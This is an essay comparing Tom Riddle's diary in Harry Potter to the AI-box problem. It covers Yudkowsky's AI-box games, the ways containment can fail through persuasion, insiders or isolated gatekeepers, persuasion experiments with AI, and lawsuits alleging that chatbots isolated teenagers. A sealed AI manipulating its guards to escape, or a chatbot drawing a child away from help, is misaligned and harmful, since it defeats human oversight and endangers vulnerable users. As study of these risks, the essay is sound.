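# "Ginny Weasley and the Sealed Intelligence": Riddle's diary as a boxed AI

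## Riddle's diary, rationalist fan fiction and the AI-box problem

"Ginny Weasley and the Sealed Intelligence" is Harry Potter fan fiction in the rationalist tradition, a loose school of online writing whose characters get out of trouble by reasoning that readers could follow and use. In *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* (1998), the second of J. K. Rowling's novels, the schoolgirl Ginny Weasley finds a diary that answers when she writes in it, and the correspondence nearly kills her. Her situation is much like what AI safety researchers call the AI-box problem, the question of whether a highly capable AI would be safe if it could only exchange text with a person.

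### The diary in *Chamber of Secrets*

The diary once belonged to Tom Riddle, a pupil at the wizarding school Hogwarts who grew up to be Lord Voldemort, the villain of the series. Rowling tells the story from Harry Potter's point of view, so the reader learns what happened to Ginny only near the end, and fans have since put the events in order. The fullest account is in the Harry Potter Compendium, a fan-written encyclopedia. That account begins in a bookshop in the summer of 1992, where Lucius Malfoy, a rich wizard who once served Voldemort, slips the diary into one of Ginny's second-hand textbooks while publicly insulting her family.

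Ginny finds the diary among her school things and starts writing in it, and to her amazement it writes back. She tells it that her brothers tease her, that her robes and books are second-hand, and that Harry will never like her. Riddle, or whatever part of Riddle the diary holds, answers with patience and kindness. Ginny comes to think of the diary as "a friend I can carry around in my pocket".

Riddle grows stronger the more Ginny confides in the diary, until he can begin "pouring a little of my soul back into her", a boast quoted in the Harry Potter Lexicon's *The Heir of Slytherin*. By October she looks ill, but colds are going around the school, which hides the cause, and her brother Percy makes her take a potion. On 31 October Riddle takes full control of her for the first time and uses her to open the Chamber of Secrets, a vault under the school that houses a basilisk. This enormous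 snake kills anyone who meets its gaze directly and petrifies those who meet it indirectly. Its first victim is the caretaker's cat, followed by two pupils.

Ginny notices that something is wrong. She wakes with rooster feathers on her robes and cannot remember where she was during the attacks. But she confides these worries to the diary, which is causing the attacks. Her brothers think she is upset because she is fond of cats, and two of them try to cheer her up by jumping out from behind statues.

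Some weeks after Christmas she throws the diary down a toilet. Harry ends up with it, and Riddle deceives him too, showing him a memory in which Hagrid, the gamekeeper Riddle had framed, appears to be responsible for the Chamber's earlier opening. When Ginny sees that Harry has the diary, she is terrified that he will learn her secrets, so she ransacks his belongings and takes it back. Riddle begins possessing her again, and the basilisk petrifies two more girls, one of them Harry's friend Hermione. Ginny tries once to tell Harry and his friend Ron, her brother, what is happening, but she cannot get the words out, and Percy interrupts.

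By now Riddle wants to get to Harry, whose history he has learned from Ginny's diary entries. Riddle makes her write a farewell on a corridor wall and walk down into the Chamber to die. As she weakens, Riddle steps out of the diary. He has almost regained a body when Harry, who has just killed the basilisk, uses one of its fangs to stab the diary. Riddle disappears and Ginny wakes up.

Several characters comment on what went wrong. Riddle says that Ginny "opened her heart and spilled all her secrets to an invisible stranger". Dumbledore, the headmaster, refuses to blame her, because Voldemort has fooled older and wiser wizards. Her father is less gentle and reminds her that he always told her never to trust a thing that can think for itself "if you can't see where it keeps its brain". Literary critics saw a warning about media in the diary well before people were confiding in chatbots. Edward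 Duffy read it as a lesson about passively taking in information from sources that have an agenda, and Bronwyn Williams and Amy Zenger thought it resembled instant messaging or a chat room more than a book.

### What a Horcrux is

Rowling does not explain the diary until the sixth novel, when Dumbledore tells Harry that it was a Horcrux, an object that holds part of a wizard's soul so that the wizard cannot fully die when the body does. Making one requires a murder, which tears the soul, and then a spell that encases the torn part in the object. Very little can destroy a Horcrux. The Harry Potter Wiki lists basilisk venom, which is why the fang worked, and a magical fire called Fiendfyre.

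According to ShoutWiki, another fan encyclopedia, a fragment of soul does not change after it is split off. The diary therefore contains a charming boy of sixteen rather than the ruined adult he became. The Harry Potter Lexicon remarks that Riddle is telling nearly the literal truth when he says to Harry that the diary preserves "my sixteen-year-old self".

Fans have long found the diary a strange Horcrux. Voldemort's others include a locket and a ring, which can't hold a written conversation with their owners. The Harry Potter Lexicon's *The Strange Diary Horcrux* raises the possibility that Riddle had the chance of a new body only because a diary could interact with its owner in a way no other Horcrux could. MuggleNet's *The Diary of Tom Marvolo Riddle* points out a further difficulty, which is that the piece of soul that remained in Voldemort could not build itself a body by the same method.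 Rowling never fully explains how confiding in the diary helps Riddle gain a body.

### *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*

Rationalist Harry Potter fan fiction descends from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and the founder of the community blog LessWrong, published in instalments between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. In this version, Harry's aunt married an Oxford professor, and the couple brought Harry up on science and the study of human error. He arrives at Hogwarts at eleven, finds wizarding society incoherent, and starts running experiments on magic.

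Yudkowsky wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* partly to spread the habits of thought that LessWrong taught. Some reviewers praised it as brilliant, but one hostile reader complained that its characters use their intelligence mainly to manipulate one another. Manipulation is a large part of the plot. Harry's mentor for most of the book, the brilliant Professor Quirrell, turns out to be possessed by Voldemort.

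HPMOR also changes what a Horcrux is. Rowling's version stores a piece of soul, whereas Yudkowsky's works more like a backup copy of a brain. If someone picks up the device and the copy takes hold, its memories and personality merge with those of the new host. Quirrell tells Harry that such a spell does not truly defeat death. Voldemort therefore invents a better one, which LessWrong readers called "Horcrux 2.0" in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion 32*, and uses it without first testing it on anyone else. Harry himself turns out to carry a copy of Riddle's mind.

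The diary plot, though, falls outside HPMOR, which covers only Harry's first year. The events of *Chamber of Secrets* take place in his second. The same limit affected Luna Lovegood, who is Ginny's age. In *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, a 2025 interview, Yudkowsky told Gretta that Luna was too young to be at Hogwarts yet, so he included her as a writer of newspaper headlines. Anyone who wanted to see Ginny at school in this world would have to write the next year themselves.

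Many people wrote HPMOR fan fiction, with Yudkowsky's blessing. "Anyone is welcome to steal anything from any fanfiction I write," he wrote in *More Info*, a page on the HPMOR website. In 2020 LessWrong readers discussed *The Book of HPMOR Fanfics*, in which an anonymous fan had collected every continuation, alternate ending and crossover they could find. The contents page lists 96 stories, of which five are missing. The other 91 run to 12,244 pages and 3,384,120 words, about five times the length of HPMOR. The compiler ordered them roughly by when they are set and pointed readers to a family tree of the stories, drawn like a biologist's diagram of species. One reader's favourites included *Following the Phoenix*, an alternative continuation, and *Significant Digits*, a sequel that Yudkowsky had recommended, although the reader felt that its characters had drifted from the originals.

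### "Rational" and "rationalist"

Much of the discussion of such stories takes place on r/rational, a Reddit forum that had 25,965 subscribers when a mirror site copied its front page. Its moderators treat "rational" as a matter of degree. They consider a story more rational the more it explores how thoughtful people would pursue their goals and how that would affect the world around them. Clever characters, clear motives, consistent rules and an ending in which somebody solves the problem by thinking all help, but none is required. "Rationalist" fiction is a narrower class, in which the story dwells on the characters' thinking or their efforts to think better. Authors can tag a post [RT] for rational fiction or [RST] for rationalist fiction.

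Yudkowsky's own rule is stricter. In *More Info* he asks that a rationalist hero "excel by thinking", and in patterns that readers could in principle adopt. A born genius who produces gadgets by a hidden process does not qualify. Yudkowsky tested his readers on this in 2015. At the end of chapter 113 of HPMOR, Harry stands naked, holding only his wand, before Voldemort and 36 followers. Yudkowsky gave readers 60 hours to find Harry a way out, and said the book would get a shorter and sadder ending if nobody posted a workable answer. His note survives in a copy of the text on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

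He pairs the rule with what he calls the First Law of Fanfiction, under which stronger heroes must face harder problems: "You can't make Frodo a Jedi without giving Sauron the Death Star." Rowling's second novel is an obvious candidate for this treatment. Her Ginny has no idea what she is dealing with, and Riddle wins her over with little more than good manners. If Ginny checked his claims and kept track of the hours she lost, the story would need a much subtler Riddle. The children's adventure about a cursed book would then start to become a contest between a careful person and a mind that can reach her only through words.

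### The AI-box problem

Yudkowsky set out such a contest in 2002, eight years before HPMOR, on a web page that opens with an argument between two unnamed people. The first suggests keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with one channel for talking to its programmers, and letting it out only when they are convinced that it is safe. The second replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than people, but that a far more intelligent one would persuade someone to release it, however good the hardware, because "humans are not secure."

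The objection depends on what a box is for. An AI that nobody could hear from would be completely contained but useless, so a useful box needs a channel to a person who reads the AI's output and can act on it. That person is as much a part of the containment as the walls are, and strengthening the walls doesn't make the person any harder to persuade.

The first speaker gives the answer most people give, which is that they can always say no, whatever the AI says. The second replies that the AI would not have to override the speaker's decision, because it "would make you want to let it out". The two disagree about whether a resolution made beforehand can survive hours of conversation with something that thinks faster and better than the person who made it. Yudkowsky tried to settle the matter with role-play games in which he played the AI.

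In those games, and in most later writing on the subject, the gatekeeper is the person who talks to the confined mind and has the power to release it. Yudkowsky gives the gatekeeper sole power over the decision, with both the authority and the physical means to carry it out. He concedes that a real AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but that would only show that the laboratory was careless. The AI-box problem in its strict form is about a gatekeeper who is informed, authorised and determined to refuse.

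A boxed AI can also do harm without being released, if someone carries out its answers. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a close relative of the boxed AI, an "Oracle AI" that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that controlling even this was a considerable challenge. Yudkowsky mentions a gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint for a nanotechnology device that a real AI could obviously use to escape. His games do not count this as a win for the AI, since the gatekeeper never chose to free it, but a laboratory would have little reason to care about the distinction. Bostrom came to recommend confinement only as a supplement to giving an AI the right goals.

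Yudkowsky also used the phrase in connection with HPMOR. His note setting readers a 60-hour problem, preserved on Hugging Face, described one possible escape as persuading Voldemort to let Harry "out of the box". In this scenario, Harry is the prisoner and Voldemort, who is Tom Riddle, is the gatekeeper.

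## The story: authorship, publication and plot

"Ginny Weasley and the Sealed Intelligence" continues HPMOR. Fanlore, a fan-run encyclopedia of fan culture, credits the story to BayesWatch in its article *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The pen name appears to be a pun on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. The article describes the story only as "A sequel about Ginny's first year", which is the year of *Chamber of Secrets*.

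The story's text was not available, and fan listings do not outline the plot or identify the sealed intelligence. It is probably Riddle's diary, given the year. But the story is a sequel to HPMOR, in which Yudkowsky changed Horcruxes, so BayesWatch may have chosen something else or given the diary different powers. Any comparison with a boxed AI must therefore use Rowling's version of the diary.

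Yudkowsky finished HPMOR on 14 March 2015 and held back an epilogue to give fans' sequels time to establish themselves. The first sequels appeared in less than a week, according to TV Tropes' *Recursive Fanfiction*, a page about fan fiction based on other fan fiction, which gives BayesWatch's story as its example. BayesWatch therefore probably posted the opening by about 21 March, with no epilogue from Yudkowsky to follow or contradict. Yudkowsky had planned to publish the epilogue a year after the ending, but TV Tropes' *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* reports that trouble with the writing delayed it further.

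Other fans reworked HPMOR itself. Fanlore's examples include Alexander Wales's *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Zombie*, which fits in around chapter 94, and aphyer's *Nothing Left But Fire*, which replaces the final arc.

There is some evidence that BayesWatch's sequel found an audience. The reader-written *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality Wiki* on Fandom covers two unofficial sequels, this one and *Significant Digits*, and keeps their plots on separate pages to protect newcomers from spoilers. Another version of the wiki's front page on Fandom mentions only *Significant Digits*. The story's inclusion shows that somebody cared enough to document it, but not what readers thought of it.

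The listings also include no comment from BayesWatch about AI, but readers of rationalist fan fiction had met the subject before. Fanlore lists Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), in which the head of a games company builds an AI called Princess Celestia whose only goal is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". In Wales's *Branches on the Tree of Time* (2013), a time traveller goes back to help Sarah Connor repair the goals of Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

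Some readers also saw AI in HPMOR's magical objects. One critic quoted on Fanlore objected to a scene in which the Sorting Hat, which assigns new pupils to their houses, reflects on its own self-awareness. The critic called this "the Harry Potter analogue of machine consciousness" and complained that Yudkowsky was using the characters to lecture on his professional interests.

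## How closely the diary matches a boxed AI

Rowling got the idea for the diary from her sister, not from computers. Her sister used to confide in a diary and dreaded that somebody would read it, which led Rowling to imagine a diary that was itself against its owner. In a 2003 interview, quoted in the Harry Potter Lexicon's *Diary of Tom Riddle*, she said she had never been in an internet chat room when she wrote the book, but had since found the two very similar, because "you don't know who is answering you". The diary can be compared more closely with Yudkowsky's role-play games, since he wrote down exactly what the guard knows and what counts as an escape.

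### The channel and the gatekeeper

The diary matches a boxed AI most closely in how it communicates. Ginny writes in ink, her words sink into the page, and Riddle's answer appears in their place. He can't see the room she is in, and he has missed fifty years of history, so he depends on eleven-year-old Ginny for news. An AI that could communicate only through a text terminal would be in much the same position.

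But Riddle can send magic through the page as well as text, and nothing in the AI-box problem corresponds to this. Yudkowsky was defending a claim about words alone, and he calls even that claim very strong. Riddle gains Ginny's trust and learns her secrets by talking to her, but he uses magic to control her body. He never has to persuade her to open the Chamber, and it is hard to believe she would have agreed.

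Ginny is a poor match for the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper knows the AI project well and has decided in advance not to release the AI, whereas Ginny doesn't know she is guarding anything. She assumes the diary came from her parents, according to the Harry Potter Lexicon's *Ginny is possessed by Tom Riddle in his diary*, and suspects it only once she starts losing her memory and control of her body. She is more like the night janitor whom Yudkowsky left out of his games. Dumbledore would suit the gatekeeper's job best, but he never communicates with the diary.

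Lucius Malfoy also put the diary into Ginny's hands. Voldemort had told him to see that it got back into Hogwarts one day, but PotterLex, another fan encyclopedia, notes that he did not tell Malfoy it was a Horcrux. Voldemort thus wanted the diary opened, whereas the builders of an AI box want it kept shut. The nearest equivalent to Malfoy would be an insider who smuggles the AI out to a stranger, which the gatekeeper could not prevent, however resolute.

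Nobody else reads what Ginny and Riddle write to each other. The ink vanishes, leaving no record to check, and the people around her see only symptoms, which they put down to a cold or to grief over a cat. Yudkowsky's rules also isolate the gatekeeper, who may ask the AI to respond to imagined advice from friends but may not consult real friends or a committee. He suggested that other people try a variant with a committee. In one version, the AI can speak secretly to any member, who may then report the conversation to the others truthfully or falsely. A laboratory could also record every conversation, which would give it evidence that Ginny's family didn't have.

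### Release and destruction

Riddle wants a body, and he wants to finish the killing he began as a schoolboy. Once the reader knows this, there is no reason to let him out or even talk to him. A boxed AI presents a harder choice because it might be honest and because its makers want something from it. In Yudkowsky's games, the AI player may pretend to be an honest AI, and the gatekeeper has no way to tell. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and both players must treat it as real. Riddle gives Ginny sympathy, which matters a great deal to her, but she could have had it elsewhere.

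Release works differently too. In the games it is a single decision that the gatekeeper makes knowingly, and tricking someone into typing the words does not count. Riddle gets out gradually, taking over Ginny for a few hours in October and leaving the diary only at the end of the school year. She never consents to any of it, so under Yudkowsky's rules he would not have won. Yet most of the harm in the novel, including the basilisk's petrifications, happens while Riddle is still technically in the box.

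Destroying the box is easier in Rowling's novel than it would be for software, provided one knows how. Ginny's attempt to flush the diary away only passes it to Harry, but a basilisk fang destroys it, and there is no other copy of the boy inside. A running AI could have copies on other machines. HPMOR comes closer to that problem, since its Voldemort has more than a hundred Horcruxes, including the plaque on a Pioneer space probe. Once Voldemort is unconscious, Harry puts tourniquets on his wounds, because death would free the mind Harry is trying to hold. If BayesWatch kept those rules for the sequel, destroying the diary would not be enough to destroy Riddle.

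Yudkowsky's gatekeepers also have no equivalent of the basilisk fang that destroys the diary. Until the agreed time is up, they may not threaten to destroy the AI's hardware the moment it argues for its freedom. This rule makes sense in a test of conversation, but a real laboratory would have no reason to accept it.

### Arthur Weasley's rule

Ginny's father responds to the diary by warning her never to trust a thinking thing if she can't see where it keeps its brain. Word on Fire's *Horcruxes, Artificial Intelligence, and the Last Supper* (2024) starts from this warning, and Mind Matters' *Ginny Weasley Teaches Us About the Danger of AI Chatbots for Children* (2026) uses it to urge parents to make their children sceptical of artificial friends.

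Taken literally, the rule is too weak for an AI. An engineer may know exactly which building houses the computers and still not know why the AI gave a particular answer. A useful rule would require seeing the AI's reasoning, so that someone could tell whether a kind reply came from kindness or from a plan. Even then it could only be a minimum condition for trust. Lucius Malfoy meets the literal rule, since everyone knows where his brain is, yet he planted the diary.

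Also, no wizard follows the rule. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *Being Hnau in the Age of AI* (2025), an essay on which creatures count as persons, lists several thinking or half-thinking objects at Hogwarts, including the talking portraits and the Weasleys' Ford Anglia. Arthur enchanted the car himself. Gryffindor pupils, including Ginny, rely on a portrait to guard their dormitories. Wizards seem to trust such objects because the objects have behaved well so far, which is how most people come to trust software. This habit is reasonable, but it fails against Riddle, who is patient and kind to Ginny for as long as he needs to be.

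Arthur's rule does not help the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's games. A gatekeeper who asks to examine the AI's source code sees whatever the AI player chooses to describe, because Yudkowsky assumes that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. This large assumption settles by stipulation whether inspecting an AI can reveal what it is thinking, which might be the most important practical question about a real box.

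Arthur also asks Ginny why she didn't show the diary to him or her mother, though people quote this question less often. She could have done so without understanding how the diary worked. It would have brought in an adult who could recognize a suspicious object and whom Riddle had not spent months befriending.

### The role-play games

The games were Yudkowsky's reply to people who said they could always refuse to let the AI out. Two people talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character, but has to keep talking. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

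Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean that July. He would have owed Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had held out, but both released him. The only rules for these first two games were secrecy and a minimum time. He wrote the full rules afterwards, though he says he had kept to the AI's side of them in both games.

Yudkowsky played three more games after that, as he relates in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose. He won the first game, lost the other two and then stopped, because "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." He has said almost nothing about his method, except that there was no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way".

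Yudkowsky won three of five games, but five games are too few to estimate his success rate precisely. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they were not, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. His stated policy was to play only against people who wanted to use a box on a superhuman AI and could not imagine being persuaded to open it, but the last three struck him as merely curious. Those three also stood to lose far more money by giving in. The two defeats might be due to the money, the different sort of opponent or chance.

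The games are better evidence against the claim that prompted them, that no words could ever change a determined person's mind. One real counterexample would refute that claim, and Yudkowsky won three games without superhuman intelligence. But his wins may not be real counterexamples, because no AI existed and nothing would escape if the gatekeeper said yes. An argument that works on a person in a game might not work on someone guarding a dangerous machine, although a real AI could also offer real rewards.

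Nobody can check this because the transcripts are secret. Yudkowsky kept them secret so that sceptics could not read one and decide that they would have held firm. His concern about sceptics is fair, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from learning what persuaded the gatekeepers. Some people suspected that the players had colluded. Yudkowsky's two expensive defeats are evidence against that, and equally against the idea that he had an irresistible argument. One gatekeeper who let him out continued to support the use of boxes.

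*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a later first-hand account of another defeat under much the same rules. Gatekeepers who win seem more willing to publish their transcripts than those who lose, so the public record probably makes refusing to release the AI look easier than it is. Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### The chapter 113 challenge

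In 2015, Yudkowsky asked his readers to rescue Harry from Voldemort under conditions that made talking very difficult. Harry could speak only Parseltongue, the language of snakes, in which nobody can tell a lie. If he said anything in another language or raised his wand, Voldemort's followers would fire. No argument could make Voldemort good. Readers could not answer that Harry "should persuade Voldemort to let him out of the box" without working out how.

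Yudkowsky justified that last condition by arguing that anyone who knows exactly what a very clever mind would do must be at least as clever, so a reader who credits Harry with a brilliant argument has to supply it. This rule is sensible for a puzzle but would be a bad one for a laboratory, because a person can be confident of losing to a chess champion without being able to name the winning moves. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky says much the same about gatekeepers who cannot think of an argument that would move them, since they have only failed to find one so far. In a laboratory, the burden of proof therefore shifts to the designers of the box, who cannot conclude that no such argument exists just because they have not found one.

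Harry's own attempt comes after the essay, in two chapters called "Shut Up and Do The Impossible". He offers Voldemort secrets, and Voldemort listens because he wants them. Voldemort agrees to spare one person of Harry's choosing, then withdraws the offer when Harry names himself. Harry never talks his way out, but while Voldemort is listening, he uses a form of wordless magic that Voldemort does not know about to spin an almost invisible thread from the tip of his wand. Harry loops it around the followers' necks and Voldemort's wrists, then pulls it tight.

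This story about a box is rather different from the games. The gatekeeper can rely on every statement the prisoner makes, which neither Ginny nor any of Yudkowsky's opponents could do, and he is right to refuse every bargain. The conversation only gave the prisoner time. The gatekeeper loses because he left the prisoner a wand and underestimated what could be done with it.

### Two other diaries

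Rowling, like Yudkowsky, withholds the transcript. *Chamber of Secrets* reports a few of the things Ginny told Riddle but never shows their months of correspondence. A fan called Arabella filled the gap with a story that consists almost entirely of those exchanges. TV Tropes describes the story in detail on its page *The Very Secret Diary*. Arabella wrote it between the fourth and fifth novels, before Rowling revealed what a Horcrux was.

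Arabella's Ginny is a much better gatekeeper than Rowling's. Riddle thinks so little of her that he doesn't bother to keep his lies consistent, and she catches him with a few questions. She then delays his plans for several months, partly through willpower and partly by using the people who worry about her. Her friend Emma and Percy both help without knowing that Riddle exists. Emma steers her back to bed when she seems to be sleepwalking, and more than once this alone prevents a massacre. Percy takes away her wand for a while because she is behaving strangely.

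But seeing through him does not save her, because by then he can control her and has convinced her that if she confesses, she will go to prison and her family will suffer. As she lies dying, he tells her that Dumbledore could have helped. A gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's games only has to keep refusing until time runs out. This Ginny keeps refusing, but she also needs to tell somebody, and Riddle has made her too frightened to do it while she still can. In the story, unlike in the games, a prisoner may not need to win the argument if it can keep the guard from asking for help.

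*How Friendship Accidentally Saved Magical Britain*, a comedy that map_of_mysteries published between November 2021 and August 2022, gives the diary to Ginny's twin brothers, Fred and George. The twins take better precautions than anyone in Rowling's novel. According to TV Tropes, when the diary first writes back, they stop and test it with a series of spells. They continue only after finding and removing an enchantment that would have made them obsessed with writing in it.

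This Riddle has been awake in the diary for nearly fifty years with nothing to read but his younger self's entries and the books he can remember. He has come to despise Voldemort, and he is wary of any crime that might put him in a real prison. He gets out about a third of the way through the story, becomes friends with Harry and eventually kills Voldemort.

Riddle's character changes because he has been secretly absorbing bits of the twins' souls, and with them something like a conscience. This is less reassuring than if confinement had reformed him, and the tests did not stop him from doing it. His release is also an accident. The twins perform a ritual to force out the truth about the diary at the same moment that Riddle performs one to escape, and the two rituals together give him a body. Afterwards he cannot lie to the twins, because they share parts of a soul, but he can lie to everybody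 else. His fear of prison is an even weaker safeguard, since it would restrain him only while someone could put him back there.

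## What experiments and deployed systems show about persuasion through text

Riddle wins Ginny's trust through writing alone. Several research groups have tested whether an AI could do something similar. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants over two years and describes them in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

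### Debaters and fundraisers

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the toughest comparison with human persuaders. It reports four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 adults. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with either a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

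The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control conversation, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, members of the public by 4.7 and the AI systems by about 13. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had outperformed them, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

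The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus each of 2,888 participants gave to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional fundraisers or, in the control group, to an AI about something else. The fundraisers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The fundraisers increased the average gift by just under 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. Text can evidently get people to act, though giving up part of a £1 bonus is a far smaller step than releasing a dangerous AI.

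Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the AI's advantage to speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Riddle is similarly limited because he answers in ink, a few lines at a time. On this evidence, the models in the study would argue about as well as a champion debater if they had to write in a diary.

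Speed seems to matter because it leaves room for more factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The claims did not have to be true, because participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested falsehood more directly by having chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who talked to the misleading version reported more trust in AI than those who talked to the debunking one. A later correction reversed the effect, but Ginny never gets one because nobody else knows what Riddle is telling her.

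The effects of a single conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A separate follow-up found no detectable effect on a new donation. Ginny writes to Riddle for months, so he doesn't need the effect of any one conversation to last, but the experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

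### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a method closer to Riddle's. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

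The hidden eight-week campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If patience and concealment made written argument much more powerful, the hidden campaign should have had a larger effect. The result counts against the idea that a mind like Riddle's could persuade almost anyone of almost anything if it went slowly enough.

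But the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy. The hidden chatbot had to wait for its user to mention the policy, while the open one had a whole conversation about it. The hidden chatbot may have failed for lack of opportunity. Riddle has plenty of opportunity, since he wants to hear about Ginny and later about Harry, and she writes about both anyway.

Other researchers have tested whether hiding the intent to persuade matters by warning only some participants, with mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an AI's intention to persuade weakened its effect on all 60 British policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a little teaching about AI also helps people resist. But in *Just the Facts* (2026),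 where chatbots tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, announcing that intention made no detectable difference. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss of about 6 points from an effect of roughly 11, so the studies may not conflict. If warnings do help, Ginny is worse off than the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's games, who knew what the other player was trying to do.

### Why adults' opinions are a weak guide to Ginny

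Riddle's method is also different. In *Just the Facts*, chatbots did much worse when they had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, yet Riddle offers Ginny hardly any of either. He listens and sympathises until she relies on him. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Riddle mostly manipulates Ginny, and a survey about policy hardly measures manipulation.

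The people differ as much as the methods. An adult who has held a view on economic policy for years has probably heard the arguments against it and knows others who share it. Ginny is eleven, away from home for the first time, and has few friends. She has no earlier opinion of Riddle, and she wants him to be what he claims to be. A chatbot that moves an adult's view of a tax by 1 point in eight weeks might have a much larger effect on a child who wants its company, but the experiments don't measure that effect.

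Simon is fairly calm about AI persuasion because a persuader must first get someone's attention, whereas experimenters pay people to listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar case with evidence from the 2026 American midterm elections. When one campaign used a chatbot to message voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters messaged.

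This is a good argument about political canvassing, but it gives little reason for reassurance about the diary. The hardest step in canvassing is getting people to talk, and Ginny opens the diary herself because Riddle takes an interest in her. People who use companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, also choose to talk.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

It would be unethical to leave a child alone with a manipulative chatbot for months as an experiment, so much of what the public knows about such relationships comes from lawsuits. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service for talking with fictional characters, and had grown especially attached to one that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the company that October, alleging that its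 product had made him dependent and contributed to his death. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on what caused his death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion service. His parents' lawsuit against OpenAI quotes messages in which ChatGPT discouraged him from letting other people find out how he felt and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

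Nobody disputes that both boys died after talking at length with a chatbot. The messages in the complaints are strong evidence of what the chatbots wrote, although plaintiffs naturally pick the worst ones. It is much harder to establish that either boy would have lived without the chatbot. Someone may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair, and a few quoted messages can't distinguish this from despair the chatbot created or deepened.

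The messages to Raine most resemble Riddle's side of the diary in drawing a child away from people who could have helped. Riddle does this deliberately, but neither chatbot case requires a plan. A chatbot that is too eager to agree with its user could produce much the same conversation.

### A working copy of the diary

In July 2026 the developer Maxime Rivest turned a reMarkable, a tablet with a paper-like screen, into an imitation of Riddle's diary. The user writes on it by hand and the words fade. According to Android Authority, the software then sends a picture of the page to a language model and displays the reply in cursive, which fades too.

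An online discussion of the project turned to deaths like Raine's. One participant thought that encouraging children to kill themselves would be even more in character for Riddle than what he does in the novel. Another called the comparison between AI and the diary absurd, arguing that an unstable person who acts on a chatbot's words is no different from one who copies something on television. Others replied that a television programme does not hold a conversation with the viewer. Their argument is better, because a chatbot can adapt to what the user has just confessed, as Riddle does.

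They also disagreed about how common the harm is. One participant had found fewer than 40 reported cases worldwide and put the risk at or below that of ordinary accidents such as choking. With something like a billion people using ChatGPT alone, 40 cases would make such harm very rare. However, this count includes only cases that somebody connected to a chatbot and reported, and it leaves out children who became isolated or dependent but survived. Another participant said safeguards had improved drastically since Raine's death, and someone asked for data.

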